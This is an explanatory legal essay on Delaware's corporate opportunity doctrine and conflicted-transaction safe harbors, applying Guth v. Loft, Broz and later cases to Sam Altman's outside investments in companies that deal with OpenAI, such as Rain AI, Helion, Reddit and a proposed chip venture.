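# The corporate opportunity doctrine and the outside ventures of OpenAI's leaders

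## When does a business opportunity belong to the company?

The corporate opportunity doctrine is a rule of company law that bars directors and officers from taking for themselves business that belongs to their company. The question arises at OpenAI because its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no direct equity in the company (Business Today, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO*, 2026) but has invested in others that do business with it. Altman has repeatedly denied that these investments swayed OpenAI's decisions and, according to Outlook Business, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that he stayed out of discussions where a conflict could arise. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on May 8 that it was investigating potential conflicts of interest where nonprofit money goes into startups and other for-profit companies.

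The law below is Delaware's, because the charity that controls OpenAI is a Delaware corporation.

### Fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

A fiduciary must act for another's benefit rather than their own. A corporation's fiduciaries include its directors, who sit on its board and oversee it, and its officers, such as the chief executive, who run it from day to day. They owe the company a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests before their own. In *Guth v. Loft, Inc.*, Chief Justice Layton (1939) wrote that this duty requires directors and officers to actively protect the company's interests, and to refrain from injuring it or depriving it of a profit that their skill might properly bring to it. Difficulties arise from the second requirement because it covers business that the company does not yet have.

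A fiduciary who profits from disloyalty must give up the profit. Courts usually enforce this through a constructive trust, an order that treats property as held for the party that should have received it, regardless of whose name it is in. The company does not have to show that it suffered any loss. Layton defended this strict rule on public policy grounds, reasoning that it removes the temptation to be disloyal because the fiduciary can never keep the profit.

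### Guth v. Loft

Loft, Inc. made candy, ice cream and fountain syrups at a plant in Long Island City, New York. In 1931 it ran 115 stores, most of them in crowded areas along the Middle Atlantic coast. The trial judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Loft v. Guth* put the company's assets at $9 million. Charles Guth became its president in March 1930. He chose the directors, some of whom drew salaries from the company, and all of them served only as long as he wanted them to.

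Loft bought about 31,600 gallons of Coca-Cola syrup a year at roughly $1.48 a gallon. Guth thought such a large customer deserved a wholesaler's discount, but the Coca-Cola Company refused. On May 19, 1931, he sent his vice-president a memo asking about Pepsi-Cola at around a dollar a gallon, which would have saved Loft some $15,000 a year. The company that made Pepsi-Cola had gone into bankruptcy court the day before.

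Roy Megargel, who controlled that company, phoned Guth with a proposal, and in July they made a deal. Megargel bought the Pepsi-Cola formula and trademark out of the bankruptcy for $12,000 and put them into a new company with 300,000 shares. Megargel kept a third of the shares. Guth received a third through Grace, his family's holding company, and the last third went back into the new company's treasury to raise working capital.

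Guth put in little or no money of his own. Loft supplied nearly everything Pepsi needed, including credit, materials, a laboratory, staff, and the soda fountains that introduced the drink to new customers. Loft's board never authorized this support, which continued until Pepsi could support itself, around the end of 1934. After two more stock acquisitions, Guth and Grace held about 91 percent of Pepsi's issued shares. Guth resigned as Loft's president in October 1935, after a strike and a falling-out with most of the directors, and Loft sued for the shares.

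Loft won at trial. On appeal, Guth dropped his claim to the whole Pepsi holding and asked the Supreme Court to divide it according to what each side had contributed. His lawyers conceded, however, that there would be nothing to divide if the opportunity had belonged to Loft, so the deciding question on appeal was whether it had.

Guth first argued that Megargel had made the offer to him personally. Megargel had died and could not confirm this. Layton put the burden of proof on Guth and inferred that Megargel had approached him as Loft's president. Megargel had no money and his drink was unknown in New York, so he needed somebody who controlled soda fountains there, and Guth controlled them only through his position at Loft. Guth also questioned whether Loft could have financed the venture in 1931, but this was hard to argue because he had used Loft's money to finance it.

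Guth also argued that the businesses were different. He described Loft as a local candy retailer, while Megargel's plan called for wholesale distribution of a million gallons of syrup a year. Layton replied that Loft already did more than $800,000 a year in wholesale trade and made all the syrups it needed except cola. He agreed that Loft had no property right in Pepsi-Cola. But a soda fountain had to offer a five-cent cola, and Guth's own decision to drop Coca-Cola left Loft urgently needing a replacement just as one came up for sale.

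Guth's last argument was that a manufacturer does not compete with the shops it supplies. That is usually true, because a shop that dislikes its supplier can find another. Loft could not, because, in Layton's words, "Guth was Loft, and Guth was Pepsi." Guth set the price Loft paid and accepted it on Loft's behalf. Loft had no contract that fixed the price or guaranteed the supply. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's order, and Loft got the Pepsi shares.

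### The test and its corollary

The rule in the Pepsi-Cola case was one very long sentence. Chief Justice Veasey (1996), in *Broz v. Cellular Info. Systems, Inc*, later divided it into four numbered factors. A director or officer may not take a business opportunity if:

1. the company is financially able to exploit it;
2. it is within the company's line of business;
3. the company has an interest or expectancy in it; and
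4. taking it would put the fiduciary in a position at odds with their duties to the company.

Layton defined "line of business" broadly, to include any activity that the company has the knowledge, experience and ability to pursue, that adapts naturally to its existing business, and that suits its finances and reasonable hopes of expansion. An "interest or expectancy" can be much weaker than a legal right, as Loft's was, but the opportunity must have some connection to what the company does.

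Conversely, a director or officer may take an opportunity if it came to them as an individual rather than through their position, it is not essential to the company, the company has no interest or expectancy in it, and they have not wrongfully used the company's resources to pursue it.

The two lists differ because the corollary adds how the opportunity arrived and who paid to develop it, and omits the company's finances. Many real situations will not fully satisfy either list, so Veasey called the tests guidelines for balancing the equities of a case. No single factor decides the outcome, and the judge must weigh every factor that applies, using the facts as they stood when the opportunity appeared and ignoring how things turned out.

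### Broz v. Cellular Information Systems

Robert Broz sat on the board of Cellular Information Systems (CIS), a publicly held mobile telephone company. He was also president and sole owner of a competitor, RFB Cellular, and CIS knew it. RFB held the license for part of rural Michigan. In May 1994, a broker for the owner of the neighboring license, Michigan-2, called Broz about buying it.

The broker did not call CIS, which seemed an unlikely buyer. CIS had just emerged from bankruptcy and could not have bought the license without its creditors' approval. It had disposed of about fifteen license areas since early 1992. That same May it agreed to sell four more, which would leave it with five, none of them in the Midwest.

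Broz never formally presented the purchase to the CIS board, but he did mention it to colleagues. Richard Treibick, the chief executive, told him in June that CIS was not interested, and later testified that CIS would not have bought the license "if they offered it to us for nothing." A second director, Peter Schiff, said CIS had neither the means nor the inclination. A third, Stanley Bloch, who was also CIS's lawyer, thought the same and agreed to represent RFB in the purchase.

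Another company, PriCellular, had offered $2.00 a share to take over CIS, and it wanted Michigan-2 too. It negotiated an option to buy the license for $6.7 million, on terms that let the seller accept any rival bid at least $500,000 higher. On November 14 Broz agreed to pay $7.2 million and got the license. Nine days later PriCellular completed its purchase of CIS and replaced the board, and in March 1995 CIS sued Broz.

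CIS admitted that its old board would not have wanted the license, but argued that Broz should have asked what PriCellular would want, since PriCellular was about to own CIS. The Court of Chancery agreed. It held that Broz should have taken the matter to the board for a formal decision and imposed a constructive trust on his purchase agreement.

The Supreme Court reversed. The takeover was still speculative when Broz made his decision, because PriCellular needed $106 million, had failed to get bank loans and had postponed the closing more than once. Veasey reasoned that directors could hardly do any outside business if they had to allow for everything that might later happen to the company. At the time, CIS could not afford Michigan-2 and had no plans to acquire anything.

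The two courts also disagreed about how much weight to give the directors' testimony. Every CIS director testified that they would have rejected Michigan-2. The trial judge thought this was a weak substitute for a decision made at the time, especially because most of the directors had not known of PriCellular's plans for the license. Veasey accepted it as direct evidence of what the company wanted in 1994. The trial judge had a point, because former colleagues have reasons to be generous in hindsight, but CIS was selling licenses, which is consistent with the testimony.

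Formally presenting an opportunity to the board therefore protects a fiduciary but is not required. Veasey called it a kind of "safe harbor", a term lawyers also use for the approval procedures that protect conflicted deals. Once a board that knows the facts has turned an opportunity down, the fiduciary need not fear that a judge will later award it to the company. A director who skips that step may still act properly, but risks having misjudged whether the opportunity belonged to the company. Asking directors informally gives weaker protection. It helped Broz mainly because it tended to show that he had not acted in secret or in bad faith, and Veasey remarked in a footnote that a formal presentation might have made the lawsuit unnecessary.

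| | Guth and Pepsi-Cola | Broz and Michigan-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial ability | Yes. Loft had $9 million in assets and in fact financed the venture | No. CIS was fresh from bankruptcy and needed its creditors' consent |
| Line of business | Yes. Loft already made syrups | Yes, though CIS was selling such licenses |
| Interest or expectancy | Yes. Loft urgently needed a cola | No. CIS had no plans to acquire licenses |
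| Conflict with duty | Yes. Guth controlled both buyer and supplier | No. CIS knew of the rival firm, and Broz outbid only PriCellular |
| How the opportunity came | Through Guth's position at Loft, the court inferred | To Broz individually, from a broker |
| Use of company resources | Extensive and unauthorized | None found |
| Result | Loft received the Pepsi shares | Broz kept the license |

In both cases, the opportunity was more or less in the company's line of business. The difference is that Loft needed what Guth took and could pay for it, whereas CIS was getting rid of the kind of asset that Broz bought.

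### How courts apply the test now

In *Personal Touch Holding Corp. v. Glaubach* (2019), Chancellor Bouchard applied the test to an office building. Felix Glaubach was the co-founder and president of Personal Touch, a home healthcare company. The company had wanted more space in Jamaica, New York, for years, and in March 2013 it offered $1 million for a building next to one of its subsidiaries. The owner's plans to relocate then fell through, but its representative promised to call when the owner was ready to move.

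In 2014 Glaubach had his assistant, who was on the company's payroll, reopen the talks. Both the assistant and the seller at first believed the company was the buyer. On February 10, 2015, Glaubach said nothing at a board meeting while the chairman reported on his efforts to buy the building for the company. The next day Glaubach closed on it himself, for $1.8 million plus six months' free rent for the seller. In April he told the board about the purchase and offered to lease the building to the company.

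Glaubach argued that Personal Touch was not in the real estate business and had nearly always leased its offices. Bouchard called this a "crabbed view" of the test. The building would have housed the company's healthcare operations, and in that sense the purchase fit its business. The line-of-business factor also need not matter when a company clearly expected to get the property and was only deciding how to run or expand its existing business. Although Delaware lets a company renounce specified opportunities in advance, the clause in Glaubach's employment agreement acknowledging his outside business interests did not let him compete for a building the company was trying to buy.

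The judge valued the building at $4.5 million at the time of trial and subtracted the estimated $2.4 million Glaubach had paid, counting the free rent. The judge awarded the company the remaining $2.1 million, even though Glaubach had not yet sold the building.

Not every business idea counts as a corporate opportunity. *Corporate Opportunity Doctrine* (Emeritz and Currie, 2020) describes a 2019 case in which a retailer told a director of Outlaw Beverage, an energy-drink maker, that it would like a private-label drink. The director later developed one without using the company's money or staff. The court held that the meeting had produced only a general idea, which was not concrete enough to belong to the company. The paper also describes a nonprofit that had run a local public access television channel for five years when one of its directors secretly bid against it for the next contract.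 The director claimed to have resigned already. The court let the nonprofit's claim go forward, without deciding whether it was true, because with only two bidders the nonprofit could reasonably have expected to keep the channel. The doctrine evidently applies to charities as well as businesses.

Financial ability is the least settled of the four factors because Delaware courts have no single standard for it. Some have asked whether the company was actually insolvent, others whether it was able to commit capital. The choice of standard could decide the case for a young company. A fiduciary who wants the opportunity also has an incentive to conclude that the company can't afford it.

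Vice Chancellor Parsons addressed that worry in *In re MobilActive Media, LLC* (2013). Terry Bienstock, a former general counsel of Comcast's cable business, and Silverback, a British technology company, had formed a joint venture for interactive advertising in North America. Their agreement required each to bring any new opportunity in that field to the venture. Silverback instead bought five companies for itself, and its successor sold the whole business in 2011 for about $100 million. The judge found that four of the purchases belonged to the venture. The fifth, an agency that worked in print and direct mail, fell outside the venture's business.

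Silverback argued that the venture could not have afforded these companies. The partners had put in only $46,500 each, and the venture had earned $36,625 in revenue. Parsons rejected the defense, chiefly because Silverback had broken its contractual promise to present such opportunities. He added that Bienstock had testified that he had enough money to join in the purchases. Bienstock had refused to hand over his financial records, which the judge found "puzzling," but Silverback had never asked the court to compel him. Parsons also drew a policy reason from an older federal case: managers have less reason to make their company richer if they can take its opportunities whenever it lacks the money to pursue them. Silverback had to give up its profits from the four purchases.

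The law firm Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Corporate Opportunity Doctrine* concluded that the decision "significantly undercuts" the defense of inability to pay. That is fair where a contract requires the fiduciary to present opportunities. Without such a contract, CIS's inability to pay still counts in Broz's favor, and a trial court cannot overrule the Supreme Court.

### Taking from the company and selling to it

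Usurpation is the wrongful taking of a corporate opportunity. It is a different wrong from an interested transaction, in which the company deals with one of its fiduciaries or with a business in which that fiduciary has a stake. Glaubach was liable for one of each. He usurped an opportunity by buying the building, and the interested transaction was a lease of another property to Personal Touch from a firm that he and the chairman owned equally. Glaubach signed the lease for Personal Touch and the chairman signed for the landlord. The rent exceeded the market rate by about $1.27 million over five years, and Bouchard ordered Glaubach to pay his half, $635,000.

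The claim over the building was about whether the company should have had the chance to buy it, and paying the seller a fair price was no excuse. The claim over the lease was only about the rent, since nobody said that the company should have owned the property. A chief executive can therefore invest in a business that the company could never have claimed and still wrong the company by selling to it on unfair terms. An executive can also usurp an opportunity without ever doing business with the company.

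Guth both took Pepsi-Cola for himself and sold its syrup to Loft on terms he set as buyer and seller, while running the new business on Loft's money. H2O's casebook note *Guth v. Loft* separates his use of Loft's resources from his taking of the opportunity and includes a question for students about which remedy fits each. Guth plainly owed compensation for the money and staff time, and his proposal on appeal to divide Pepsi according to contributions would have kept the remedy close to that. Loft instead received the shares themselves, worth many millions of dollars by 1939, because the opportunity to acquire them had belonged to Loft.

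## Were OpenAI's deals with companies Altman partly owned improper?

A company may do business with a firm that its chief executive partly owns. Whether the deal is proper depends on who approved it, what they knew and, if the approval was defective, whether the terms were fair. Nothing public proves that OpenAI's deals with Altman's companies failed this test. But OpenAI has disclosed little about what its directors knew at the time, so it is hard to be sure that the deals passed.

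In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The fusion company Helion Energy accounted for about $1.7 billion, the financial software company Stripe for $633 million, and Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-aging drugs, for $258 million. These figures don't show how much of that value came from the companies' business with OpenAI.

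### The law on conflicted deals

Judges usually presume that directors acted properly and leave business decisions alone. Delaware courts developed a much stricter test, called entire fairness, for transactions in which a fiduciary has a conflict of interest. The conflicted fiduciary must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The law firm Mayer Brown calls the test "onerous and fact-intensive."

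For decades, under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, a conflict of interest alone did not make a contract void or voidable if informed directors or shareholders had approved it, or if it was fair. But the section left fiduciary standards to the courts (Goodwin, 2025), so a contract could be valid while the executive behind it still owed damages.

The legislature rewrote the section in March 2025. A court now cannot award damages or other relief against a director or officer because of the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions in the Delaware Code:

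1. The board or a committee knows the material facts about the conflict and the deal, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence.
2. Disinterested shareholders approve the deal in an informed and uncoerced vote.
3. The deal is fair to the corporation and its shareholders.

Under the safe harbors, a disinterested director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it could reasonably be expected to impair the director's judgment. If most of the board is conflicted, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend the deal.

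The facts the directors must know include any part the executive played in starting or negotiating the deal. The statute therefore lets a chief executive propose and even negotiate a deal with a company he partly owns, as long as the directors know of his role. A deal outside the safe harbors is not automatically wrongful. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026) notes that the section is not written as the only way to cleanse a transaction.

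A shareholder challenged the new law in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. He argued that it took away powers that the state constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery, and that it eliminated claims over past deals. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. According to the law firm Cooley, the court reasoned that the Court of Chancery has lost no jurisdiction because it still hears these claims, though under a different standard. The justices also doubted that a shareholder has a vested right to a particular remedy. Even if he did, the law only had to be reasonably related to a legitimate legislative aim.

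### Does section 144 cover OpenAI?

The OpenAI nonprofit has no shareholders, but it can still use most of section 144. Section 114 of the Delaware Code applies the corporation law to nonstock corporations, and for nonprofits it leaves out only section 144's shareholder vote. The nonprofit can rely on approval by disinterested directors or proof of fairness.

Before October 2025, OpenAI ran much of its business through limited liability companies (LLCs). An LLC's dealings with its own managers fall under a separate statute, not section 144, and under the LLC's own agreement, which can narrow or remove fiduciary duties. But section 144 does cover deals between a corporation's subsidiaries and businesses in which the corporation's directors or officers have a stake. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board for nearly all of the relevant period, so section 144 probably covers deals made by the LLCs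 under the nonprofit.

The new section also applies to old deals, unless a lawsuit over them was already pending. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) gives the cut-off as February 17, 2025, the day the bill was introduced. Musk filed his federal suit on August 5, 2024, according to the Daily Journal, so the new safe harbors would not apply to any challenge that suit made to these deals, but the new section would apply to a suit filed over them today.

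Even if a deal falls within a safe harbor, a court can block or undo it if it violated the company's bylaws or certificate of incorporation. After Altman's brief removal in November 2023, a new board adopted stricter conflict-of-interest policies and set up an audit committee, but Business Today reports that OpenAI never published the details.

### Rain AI

Rain AI set out in 2017 to design chips that process data close to where they store it, to save time and power. Altman invested in its seed round in 2018, according to The Information, and put in more than $1 million. He was then a director of OpenAI and the head of Y Combinator, a startup incubator that also backed Rain. In 2019 OpenAI signed a nonbinding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips when they became available. By then Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, as Data Center Dynamics notes.

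The claim that Altman's investment in Rain usurped an opportunity is weak. OpenAI in 2018 was a nonprofit research lab that used chips but did not buy shares in startups. A court could perhaps stretch its line of business to include chip design, but there is no sign that OpenAI wanted or expected a stake in Rain. Unlike Loft, which needed a cola to sell, OpenAI could buy Rain's chips without owning any of the company. Altman also probably got the chance to invest through his work as a startup investor.

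The letter is harder to defend, because Altman ran the buyer and owned part of the seller. Section 144 used to cover a "contract or transaction." The Delaware State Senate's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) changed this to an "act or transaction," which more easily covers a nonbinding letter. To use the first safe harbor, Altman would have to show that OpenAI's directors knew about his Rain shares and approved the letter anyway. It is not public whether they did. Business Today reports that some of the directors who removed him in 2023 felt they had too little information to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals, but that complaint was about his whole portfolio and does not establish what the board knew about Rain in 2019.

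Altman could also argue that the letter was fair. OpenAI committed no money and never bought a chip. A person with knowledge of the agreement told The Information that any purchase depended on a successful pilot, which is a sensible condition for an untested product.

But a letter can help an investor even if the customer never buys anything. In April 2022 Rain raised $33 million in a round led by Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of Saudi Aramco. WIRED obtained the deal documents, which cited both Altman's investment and OpenAI's letter as reasons to back the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million*. These two reasons were not fully independent, because Altman also ran OpenAI.

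OpenAI apparently got nothing for this endorsement. Large customers sometimes ask a young supplier for warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price, in return for an early order. A judge testing the letter for fairness could consider whether a negotiator with no stake in Rain would have asked for something similar. Because OpenAI could ignore the letter, such a negotiator may well have asked for nothing.

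There would be little to recover in any case. Rain failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its employees, and its collapse probably erased any value the 2022 round had added to Altman's shares. OpenAI considered acquiring Rain but bought only some of its patents, for a price that is not public. That purchase was also an interested transaction and needed its own disclosure and approval.

### Helion

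Altman became Helion's chairman in 2015 and supplied $375 million of a $500 million funding round in 2021. He confirmed at trial that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reported. Helion has no revenue, and nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024. OpenAI has never bought or received power from Helion, and Altman described the agreement as giving it the opportunity to do so later. A second agreement followed in March 2026, the month he left Helion's board. He said he knew about it but not its details. It is probably the contract that Business Today describes, which gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035,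 about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce.

According to Business Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, in a round valuing the company at about $35 billion. Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work, and OpenAI declined.

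Altman's $1.65 billion stake in Helion comes to 30.6 percent of the company at its previous valuation of $5.4 billion. The table shows what the same percentage would be worth at the later valuations, before dilution by new shares.

| | Helion's valuation | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Funding round of June 2026 | $15.5 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Altman's proposal to OpenAI | $35 billion | $10.7 billion |

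The proposal would therefore have raised the value of his stake by about $9 billion, or 18 times what OpenAI would have invested. Dilution from the planned $1 billion round would have reduced his percentage by only about a thirtieth. The gain would have existed only on paper until he sold shares. But Altman has used startup shares as collateral for a credit line from JPMorgan, according to Business Today, so a higher valuation could help him before any sale.

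Investors later paid less than half the proposed price. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* that the investment firm Thrive Capital led a $465 million round in June. At that price, the shares OpenAI would have bought for $500 million would have been worth about $220 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because OpenAI's participation might have made Helion more valuable. But Business Today describes Thrive as closely associated with Altman, so even the lower price did not come from a fully independent investor.

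Because OpenAI rejected the proposal, there was no interested transaction, and the company lost little beyond its employees' time. If Altman disclosed his stake, he was entitled to propose the deal. The refusal also suggests that someone at OpenAI could turn down an investment the chief executive favored.

The power agreements matter more legally because OpenAI signed them. They have a reasonable business case, since OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity and both Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor made agreements with Helion in 2023. In October 2026 the US government was planning to invest $175 million in Helion, according to *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* (Stenlund, 2026). But *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company had become less definite about when it would sell fusion power. OpenAI's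 right to buy that power could turn out to be worthless.

Helion benefits from the contract either way. Business Today reports that the company has cited the 50-gigawatt agreement in talks with prospective investors, much as Rain cited its letter. In Helion's case, though, Altman owned about a third of the company, and its valuation nearly tripled. Nobody has shown how much of the increase came from OpenAI's name, and Helion had also reported technical progress before the June round, including plasma temperatures above 150 million degrees Celsius in its test machine.

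Altman reportedly asked SoftBank to back Helion as well, while the Japanese group was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Section 144 is of little use here, because an investment by SoftBank in Helion is not a transaction with OpenAI. A critic would have to argue that Altman used his position at OpenAI to raise money for a company he partly owned. Proving that would require evidence that SoftBank felt pressure or that OpenAI gave something up. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff but does not show that SoftBank was pressured or that OpenAI gave anything up.

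### Reddit, Cerebras and Brockman's stakes

The Reddit deal shows how an executive can negotiate with a company he partly owns and still comply with section 144. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to a content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire describes as a $200 million data deal. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. Molo told Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve the final terms.

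Altman called this a "standard corporate recusal," but that term doesn't fit his role in negotiating the deal. Legally, the directors' approval matters more than the label. If the disinterested directors knew about his shares and his part in the talks, and approved the terms in good faith, the first safe harbor protects him.

The case against Altman is weaker for Cerebras, a chip maker. Molo questioned him about its $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025, less than a thousandth of the $4 billion fortune Forbes estimated he had. A financial interest of any size brings a deal within section 144, but a stake this small is unlikely to have determined where OpenAI spent $10 billion.

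The investments of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, complicate the approvals. The House Oversight Committee noted trial disclosures that he holds stakes in two Altman-backed startups and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Mathur names him as a backer of Helion. Brockman sat on OpenAI's board when Altman recommended Helion to it in 2022. If he already had these interests, he could hardly have counted as disinterested in a Helion deal. He left the board in November 2023, before the first Helion agreement, but he remained an officer, so the directors still needed to know about his stake, and Altman's recusal would not have resolved Brockman's conflict.

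### What can recusal fix?

Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. A Helion spokesperson also said he had recused himself. Asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." He also said he had fully disclosed his conflicts, The Mendocino Voice reported. His lawyers later called Molo's cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew.

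Molo answered that Altman had still promoted Helion to OpenAI. Both accounts can be true, because Altman's definition of recusal leaves out everything before the decision. Section 144 permits that kind of promotion if the directors know about it. They plainly knew that Altman was recommending Helion, because he recommended it to them. It is less clear whether they also knew how much of Helion he owned and how much it needed customers and cash.

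Recusal by itself does not satisfy section 144 either. The first safe harbor requires a vote by disinterested directors, so approval by a manager who reports to Altman would not be enough. Altman said the board was to approve Reddit's terms, but it is not clear who approved the Helion agreements in his place. If the directors did not, he would have to show that the agreements were fair.

Even if the board votes properly, the employees who evaluate a deal still work for the chief executive. When OpenAI was considering the $500 million investment, Altman had recused himself from the formal decision, but some employees avoided the internal channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Under those conditions, directors may not get an honest assessment from staff. They could hire outside experts or have the staff report directly to a committee.

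Altman's conflict also extended beyond the Helion agreements. He testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he also chaired Helion's board. If OpenAI signs a long contract with a rival power company, it may need less power from Helion. Altman would therefore have an interest in that contract even if he stepped out of the Helion talks.

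Altman's recusal from OpenAI's negotiations with a company is also no defense to a claim that he had earlier usurped OpenAI's opportunity to invest in it.

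## Did any outside venture take an opportunity that OpenAI could have claimed?

Based on public information, probably no outside venture took an opportunity that OpenAI could have claimed. The closest case is a chip company for which Altman sought investors in 2023, while OpenAI was considering making chips itself. That company apparently never got beyond talks, so Altman gained nothing that a court could award to OpenAI.

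Nobody appears to have applied the corporate opportunity doctrine to OpenAI's leaders by name, either in court or in a law journal. Musk's lawsuit comes closest. His *First Amended Complaint* (2024) included claims for breach of fiduciary duty and for self-dealing under section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, but section 5233 covers deals between a charity and its own directors, not business the charity never got. The analysis below therefore doesn't rest on any pleading or judgment, and a judge could weigh the same facts differently.

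### The chip company

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman was trying to raise billions of dollars for a chip company code-named Tigris. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), the company would have made tensor processing units, which are chips specialized for AI, and undercut Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market. The chips would also have made ChatGPT cheaper to run.

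That October, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was also considering developing its own chips and had evaluated a possible acquisition, according to DCD's *Before he was fired, OpenAI's Altman sought billions for AI chip venture*. OpenAI hired the former lead of Google's tensor processing unit as its head of hardware. DCD's *OpenAI's Sam Altman in discussions with investors and chip manufacturers* attributes Tigris to OpenAI's growing need for chips and its wish to rely less on Nvidia.

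These facts give OpenAI a fairly strong claim to an interest or expectancy. OpenAI needed chips and was looking into making them, much as Loft needed a cola and was looking for one when Guth took Pepsi. It is not public whether OpenAI's board had adopted a chip plan or managers were only studying the idea. This matters because a judge would find it easier to protect an adopted plan than an idea still under study.

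Whether the chip venture was in OpenAI's line of business is less clear. OpenAI sold no chips, but it would have used them in its own servers, which fits Bouchard's reasoning about the Personal Touch building. A company that competes with Nvidia, though, would presumably sell to other customers too, and that business is very different from running an AI lab.

OpenAI's financial ability is more fairly judged by whether it could have raised the money from the same investors as Altman, since he was not going to pay for the ventures himself. He was seeking tens of billions of dollars for the chip company and a device company together, probably far more than OpenAI could have paid from its own funds. SoftBank and others wanted to join a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and ended up on a waiting list. Fortune reported that Altman meanwhile urged investors to consider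 his new ventures. The waiting list shows that rich investors wanted more of OpenAI than they could get, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI could have financed a chip maker, because the cash from that sale would have gone to employees.

The waiting list is also relevant to whether the opportunity came to Altman through his position as OpenAI's chief executive. Investors hoping for OpenAI shares had reason to deal with him in that role, much as Megargel, in Layton's view, had approached Guth as the president of Loft. Altman could answer that he had spent years in startup investing and could get meetings without OpenAI's name. Several venture firms were ready to back any company he formed, and Vinod Khosla, the founder of one of them, said so publicly after the dismissal. Nobody has reported whether Altman used OpenAI's staff or money on the project.

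The conflict with Altman's duties would have been serious, because Tigris would have sold chips to OpenAI while he ran OpenAI and, assuming he kept a stake, owned part of Tigris. Showing that OpenAI got cheaper chips would not have helped him, since Loft was awarded the Pepsi shares even though it had received its cola.

The claim could fail if OpenAI was going to own Tigris, because Altman would then have been raising money for his employer. OpenAI's role in the company was unclear at the time. The claim could also fail if the directors knew the terms of the venture and agreed to it. Fortune reported that Altman's side ventures had complicated his already strained relationship with the board, which suggests that directors had heard something about them, but not that they knew the terms or had agreed.

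The plan later grew into a proposed network of chip factories, and Altman discussed it with the Abu Dhabi investment group G42, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI's Altman Seeks Billions For AI Chip Manufacturing Venture*. No separate company is known to have come of it, and without one there are no shares to put under a constructive trust. OpenAI could perhaps have complained if the fundraising had drawn investors away from OpenAI, but there is no sign that this happened.

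### The device company

In 2023, Altman was also raising money for an AI device that he was developing with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. OpenAI had a weaker claim to this opportunity because nothing public shows that it was planning its own device at the time. A device built around OpenAI's models might count as a natural extension of its business under Layton's broad definition, but OpenAI had no urgent need for one because people already used ChatGPT on other companies' phones and computers.

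The device business ended up at OpenAI, which agreed in May 2025 to buy io, Ive's device startup, in a stock deal worth about $6.5 billion. A critic could now dispute only the purchase's approval and price. If Altman had a stake in io, which is not established, the purchase was an interested transaction and section 144 would apply.

Even a fair price might not have fully resolved the problem, because if the opportunity had belonged to OpenAI from the start, OpenAI would have paid for a business that it could have claimed from Altman. Glaubach put Personal Touch in a similar position when he offered to lease it the building. This argument is hard to make about io because evidence that OpenAI wanted a device in 2023 is missing.

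### Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Stoke Space, based near Seattle, is developing a fully reusable rocket. Altman approached it in the summer of 2025 and proposed that OpenAI acquire it or take a controlling stake, according to Business Today. The pitch included data centers in space. Altman's husband had already invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the family office. *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line*, a partial reprint of the *Wall Street Journal* article that broke the story, names Altman himself as the shareholder, but he has a conflict in either case.

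On this account, Altman brought the opportunity to OpenAI rather than usurping it. As with Helion, the objection would be that OpenAI's money would have raised the value of shares his family held. But two earlier summaries allow another reading. GeekWire reported that Altman looked into assembling the funding for an investment in Stoke, and Goel wrote in *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?* that Altman explored raising funds to buy or partner with a rocket company. If he meant to control Stoke himself, with other people's money, OpenAI might have had a claim.

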